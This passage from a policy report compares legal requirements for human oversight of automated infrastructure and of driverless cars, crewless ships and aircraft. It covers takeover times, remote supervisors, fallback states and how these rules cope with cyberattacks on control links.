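| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | From Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | Only for biometric identification | Yes | Optional |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers of new machines | From Jan 2027 | No | Emergency stop on most machines | No manual mode required |
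| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | From Dec 2027; reporting since Sept 2026 | No | No | Essential functions protected |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Since Oct 2024 | No | No | Continuity plan |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that automate decisions about people | Since May 2018 | Human involvement, with exceptions | Human review in some cases | No |
| US pipeline control rooms | Mainly larger operators | Phased in from 2010 | No | Yes | Yearly test of manual operation plan |
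| US pipeline valves | Operators of most new or replaced large lines | Since 2022–23 | No; closure may be automatic | Remote closure is one option | Closure within 30 minutes |
| US water law and licensing | Mainly systems serving over 3,300 people for planning; certified operators more widely | Current plans since 2018 law | No | Certified operator available | Emergency plan |
| US grid standards | Operators of the high-voltage grid | Since 2007 | No | Certified staff on duty | Backup for control centre |
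| US nuclear rules | Reactor owners | In force, under revision | Consent for some equipment | Operator always at the controls | Automatic shutdown |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | Nobody | Advice since Dec 2025 | Suggested for critical actions | Recommended | Recommended |
| NIST guide | No private owner | Advice; draft revision 2026 | No | Recommended | Recommended |

Human oversight requirements depend more on an organisation's sector and size than on how quickly a bad command could hurt someone. An American pipeline company must check whether its staff have time to respond to alarms, but a small water utility has no comparable federal duty, even if its chemical pumps could harm people. In Europe, an AI pressure sensor may need human oversight, while an ordinary controller running the same pump does not, although attackers have mostly targeted ordinary controllers.

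The rules also do little to ensure that the operator sees accurate information. Pipeline operators must compare displays with field equipment after relevant changes, but an attacker can falsify a display between these checks. None of the general oversight rules in the table requires a separate gauge beside every safety-critical display. An owner could comply with Article 14 by training an attentive operator and providing a stop button, even if the operator still relies on readings that an intruder controls.

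Similarly, no rule in the table sets a general minimum number of hours for manual operation, so a continuity plan may satisfy a regulator even if nobody has tested it for more than a few hours.

Regulators may not know what equipment they need to oversee. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports that, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and IoT devices. CISA can issue binding orders to such agencies but not to private or local operators, and it has issued none that sets minimum practices for federal OT. Even a complete list would not show which devices act without human involvement, so owners would need to record that separately for each safety-critical decision.

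## What human oversight do regulators require of driverless vehicles, ships and aircraft?

Legislators wrote most traffic, shipping and aviation law for vehicles with a responsible person on board. Newer rules let that person work from a control room, or give most of the driver's duties to a company. In some places, cars and cargo ships can now legally travel with no one at the controls, but airliners still need pilots. Several of the rules require a vehicle to stop or reach another safe state if it loses contact with its supervisors. Hardly any limit how long a remote supervisor can take to act or how many vehicles one person can supervise.

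### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, which many regulators use.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
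| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The main legal boundary lies between automation Levels 2 and 3. In a presentation on vehicle regulation, Bocharov (2021) says a Level 2 driver is always engaged in controlling the car, while Level 3 needs only a user who is ready to take over. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, keeps the driver responsible even when the car itself starts a manoeuvre. It also lists overreliance as a possible safety risk.

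Robotaxis operate at Level 4. The levels describe how a car and a person divide the driving, so a higher level does not mean the car is safer or harder to attack.

### UN Regulation 157: ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

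The driver may stop watching the road but must stay available. The car checks for signs such as eye movements or use of the controls, and it treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have appeared in the past 30 seconds. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic stop. It can begin sooner after a severe failure, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a crash is imminent.

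At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop, it needs another 163 metres. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in the studies described earlier, though some drivers took much longer to steer steadily again.

The ten seconds begin only when the car signals the driver to take over. Falsified sensor data could prevent that signal, and the driver could legally be watching a film at the time. The driver can take control at any time with the steering wheel or pedals, but these may also depend on computers that an attacker can reach, as the Jeep's brakes did.

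### The new UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules that also cover cars in which nobody is ready to take over the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Neither set was binding on manufacturers in early December 2026.

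The first, UN Regulation 185, lets a manufacturer obtain approval in one country and have others recognise it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 as the expected date.

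The second is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can build into their own laws. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that cannot do so must notify the forum and explain why.

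*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of automated driving system, one that needs a fallback user and one that does not. In the first, the car must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. In both, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state if nobody takes over.

The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers show that they meet it mainly with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Officials who drafted the rules said they rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail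 tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This suits a technology that can fail in too many ways to test one by one, but the result then depends on how well each authority can examine the safety case.

The rules are vague about remote staff. Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarises a proposal to fix this in the next version. The drafters had also failed to agree on what "remote intervention" means. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would explain it as help with a decision while the car keeps doing all the driving.

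The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, define a remote intervention operator, who can carry out an on-board operator's tasks where this is safe but may not drive the vehicle, according to DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a French transport ministry paper.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles on approved routes and in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure someone fills this role.

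Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and a driverless car can pass it only by crossing a solid white line. The car stops and proposes to cross the line. The supervisor checks the situation and approves, and the car drives round the van. This is human-in-the-loop control for the unusual decision. Ordinary driving remains fully automated, and the supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously.

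The law also requires the car to refuse any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger someone. The car must then put itself in a "minimal-risk state", which usually means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It must also enter this state if the radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it.

This is one of the clearest ways road law deals with an attack on a supervisor's connection, but it works only if the car detects the unauthorised access. An intruder using the supervisor's account might look legitimate. The main protection would then be the car's duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres, provided its sensors were still accurate.

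### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes most of the driver's responsibility while an approved system is driving. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if no one is controlling it or monitoring it so that they can intervene immediately, so a car that needs constant supervision to be safe does not qualify.

Some approved cars will carry a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control. This person cannot normally be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again after taking over or when the handover period ends. That period must be long enough for the person to prepare safely, and the car must be able to deal with someone who does not respond.

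Other cars will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator, normally a company, will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Another company, usually the developer, must ensure that the car drives safely and legally. Investigators of a crash like the one in Tempe would therefore start with these companies rather than with a distracted employee.

The Act leaves most practical details to later regulations, including how operators must staff their control rooms. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for passenger services before then.

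### California and the US government

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time.

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), both kinds of remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. They need training and a valid driving licence, but the licence can come from another country, so companies can place these staff outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but this limit does not apply to lighter vehicles.

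Since July 2026, a driverless-car company must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers has to know the car's situation. Before this rule took effect, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes during the San Francisco power cut. The 30-second limit applies to answering the call, not to moving or stopping the car, which at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 metres in that time.

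Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. This would help fire engines reach a burning building, but someone who faked the order might clear or disrupt a whole district. Companies therefore need a reliable way to check who sent it.

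Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to drive it away, in person or remotely. The reports include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped together. Regulators could use the reports to detect an attack on a fleet, though probably not while it was happening.

The January 2026 draft rules in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) define cybersecurity to include protecting remote assistance systems, and make cybersecurity part of the company's safety case. The new rules do not change the state utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxi services (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)).

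No federal vehicle safety standard sets requirements for remote staff. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects, order recalls and require crash reports. A company could therefore face detailed rules for its control room in California and few or none in another state.

### China's limit of three taxis per person

China has one of the few numerical limits on remote supervision. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued trial guidelines that let fully automated taxis operate in designated areas with no staff on board, if the city government agrees. The company must have at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis.

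In the earlier example of a remote supervisor, cutting the number of cars from 20 to three would raise the chance of preventing a sudden crash from at most 7.5% to 50%, because each round of checks would take only nine seconds. That is still a poor safeguard against a sudden attack, but one person could handle most slower problems across three cars.

Responsibility has also moved towards companies. Under regulations that the city of Shenzhen introduced in 2022, the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle is liable when the vehicle causes a crash, and can seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused it.

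China helped write the UN's global rules for automated driving, along with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan (*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, People's Daily Online, 2026). It is preparing mandatory national standards that will add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*).

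### UN Regulations 155 and 156: security and updates

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cyber risks from a vehicle's design until after its sale. The manufacturer has to:

- identify the threats to each type of vehicle, including false messages and attacks through its suppliers or servers
- protect the vehicle against those threats and test the protection
- monitor for attacks and respond to them
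- report the results to the approval authority at least once a year.

The authority checks both the vehicle type and the manufacturer's management system, whose certificate is valid for up to three years. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new cars since July 2024.

Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle runs, and check whether an update affects safety. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old version or go to a safe state. This fallback protects against broken updates more than malicious ones, because if an attacker got a dangerous update through the manufacturer's own approval process, the car might install it without any sign of failure.

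China has its own mandatory standards on both subjects, which have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

Neither UN regulation requires stronger security for each higher level of automation, although Regulation 155 originally covered small four-wheeled vehicles only if they had Level 3 automation or higher. Regulation 155 calls for protection in proportion to the risk, so a manufacturer should protect a driverless taxi more thoroughly than a car with a driver, but it does not specify how much more.

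A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans software for Level 3 to 5 driving systems from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027 vehicles. It also covers software that connects cars to outside networks, whatever the car's level of automation. The ban may keep out some hostile suppliers, but a car with only American software can still have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

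### The master of a crewless ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), and governments can also apply it to smaller ones.

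Every ship must have a human master, the person in command, but the master can be in a control centre on land. If anyone is on board, the master must be too. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) allows several masters to take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. Each new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The shipping news site gCaptain sees this as an answer to who is accountable for a collision when no officer is on the bridge.

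The navigation system can steer by itself, but it may not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The master and remote operators must be able to understand the system, check its decisions and override it. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the systems it controls. Its independence is especially useful against a cyberattack.

The code is also unusually specific about an attack on the control centre. If attackers compromise the centre, a separate mechanism must cut off its communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state or is controlled from elsewhere, possibly on board. The centre may reconnect only after someone has confirmed that it is secure.

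A fallback state that works in open water may be dangerous near a bridge. The Dali hit a bridge in Baltimore about four minutes after losing power. A ship travelling at 8 knots covers nearly a kilometre in that time, and a large ship may need longer to stop. The code allows for ships that need several fallback states, and requires those states to avoid harm to people and infrastructure. It also requires an anchor that can be dropped automatically or remotely. These measures don't guarantee enough room to stop, so a port may still want tugs or a crew aboard for the last part of the voyage.

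The code lets one control centre run several ships and does not set a maximum. Each ship needs a document stating its minimum staffing, and each flag state must approve the centre's combined plan for keeping watch. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. These checks can take account of the ships and routes better than a fixed ratio could, but they depend on regulators considering an emergency that affects several ships at once. The code does require the centre to raise an alarm when something abnormal affects more than one ship.

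### Levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority people keep. Its levels apply to air traffic control and maintenance as well as flying. The examples below show how they might apply to a plane that has to divert because of bad weather.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports a person's awareness | Shows which airports are open |
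| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Recommends one of them |
| 2A | Carries out tasks that a person directs | Flies the diversion the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Shares decisions with a person who supervises | Changes the route as the storm moves, while the pilot can overrule it |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in after an alert | Diverts by itself and alerts someone if it has a problem |
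| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Diverts with nobody able to intervene |

Levels 1B and 2A keep a person in the loop, and Level 2B puts a person on the loop. An attacker who silenced the alert would remove most of the safety advantage that Level 3A appears to have over Level 3B.

The classification guides developers and does not permit flights without pilots. EU rules require at least two pilots on commercial jets, and US rules for airlines are similar. Manufacturers had hoped to have one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In 2025, after a study it had commissioned, EASA concluded that such flights could not yet be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

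In the United States, the standard rules for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) allow a remote pilot to fly only one at a time, although the regulator can grant exemptions. The EU requires many drones to have a control link protected against unauthorised access. If they lose the link, they must recover it or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to people below.

### Who can stop the vehicle, and what if the link is attacked?

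| Rules | Who can stop it or take over? | How fast? | Through what channel? | What if the channel is attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver or the car | Driver at once; car normally waits at least 10 seconds after an unanswered request | Steering wheel and pedals | Manufacturer must manage the risk under Regulation 155 |
| UN Regulation 185 (from Jan 2027) | The car; a fallback user in some cars | Depends on the car's design | Controls on board; most remote functions undefined | Mainly left to Regulations 155 and 156 |
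| German law | Technical supervisor or the car | Supervisor must act immediately when alerted | Protected radio link | Car goes to a minimal-risk state |
| UK Act | The car, the user-in-charge or the licensed operator | Handover long enough to be safe; other details left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| California | Remote staff or the car | No limit for stopping; 30 seconds to answer emergency services | Communication link | Company must plan for cyber risks and explain how a failed car stops |
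| IMO code (voluntary) | Master, remote operator or the ship | Override must work immediately | On-board controls or an authenticated link | Ship isolates the control centre, then uses a fallback state or another place of control |
| EU airliner rules | Two pilots | At once | Cockpit controls | Pilots need no link to the ground to fly |

"Immediately" in these rules usually describes how fast the equipment or person must respond once someone knows there is a problem. The rules mostly set no limit on how long it can take to notice a problem that the vehicle has not reported.

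If vehicles must stop when they lose their link, an attacker who jams the mobile network in part of a city might stop every driverless car there. Cars could reduce the disruption by finishing a short manoeuvre and leaving the main road before stopping, if their sensors still worked.

In California, every remote assistant must be able to immobilise a car, so an intruder who took over one assistant's account might be able to stop many cars. A company could reduce this risk by letting one person stop a few cars but requiring a second person to approve a command to stop the whole fleet. Waiting for that approval would slightly delay the response to a real attack.

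### The case for removing the person on board

The main safety argument is that people drive badly. According to the California State Assembly's paper, around 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions every year, and automated vehicles could significantly reduce crashes. A person who only watches the automation also tends to stop paying attention, so keeping one may add less safety than it seems to. Removing the crew from a cargo ship also means fewer people can die in a fire or sinking.

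The accident figures are encouraging but limited. The same paper counts 218 crashes with injuries reported to NHTSA since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 over that distance. Even no deaths over those miles would show little about whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, though injury figures can show a difference sooner.

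Common rules may also help manufacturers make safer vehicles by letting them design for one set of requirements instead of many. UN News reports that the new regulations are meant to prevent countries from taking different approaches and to strengthen trust.

Critics answer that regulators approved the method of proving safety before anyone had much experience with it. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules, but *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. In a 2026 poll by a road safety group, cited in the Assembly paper, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% of all respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Much of the opposition therefore seems to be to weak regulation rather than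 to the cars themselves.

Critics have a stronger argument about cyberattacks. Crash statistics from years with few or no successful attacks on driverless cars cannot show how the cars would perform during an attack. Removing the person on board also removes someone who can notice smoke, switch off the power or use a manual control that doesn't need a network connection.

That loss is probably small for a car travelling at speed, but larger for one that has stopped in front of an ambulance, because a driver could move it. A ship's crew or an airliner's pilots often have minutes or hours to find another way to control the vehicle, so removing them would take away much more protection. Regulators have been right to move more slowly in aviation, and they have good reason to keep crews on large ships near ports and bridges until operators show that the fallback states work there.
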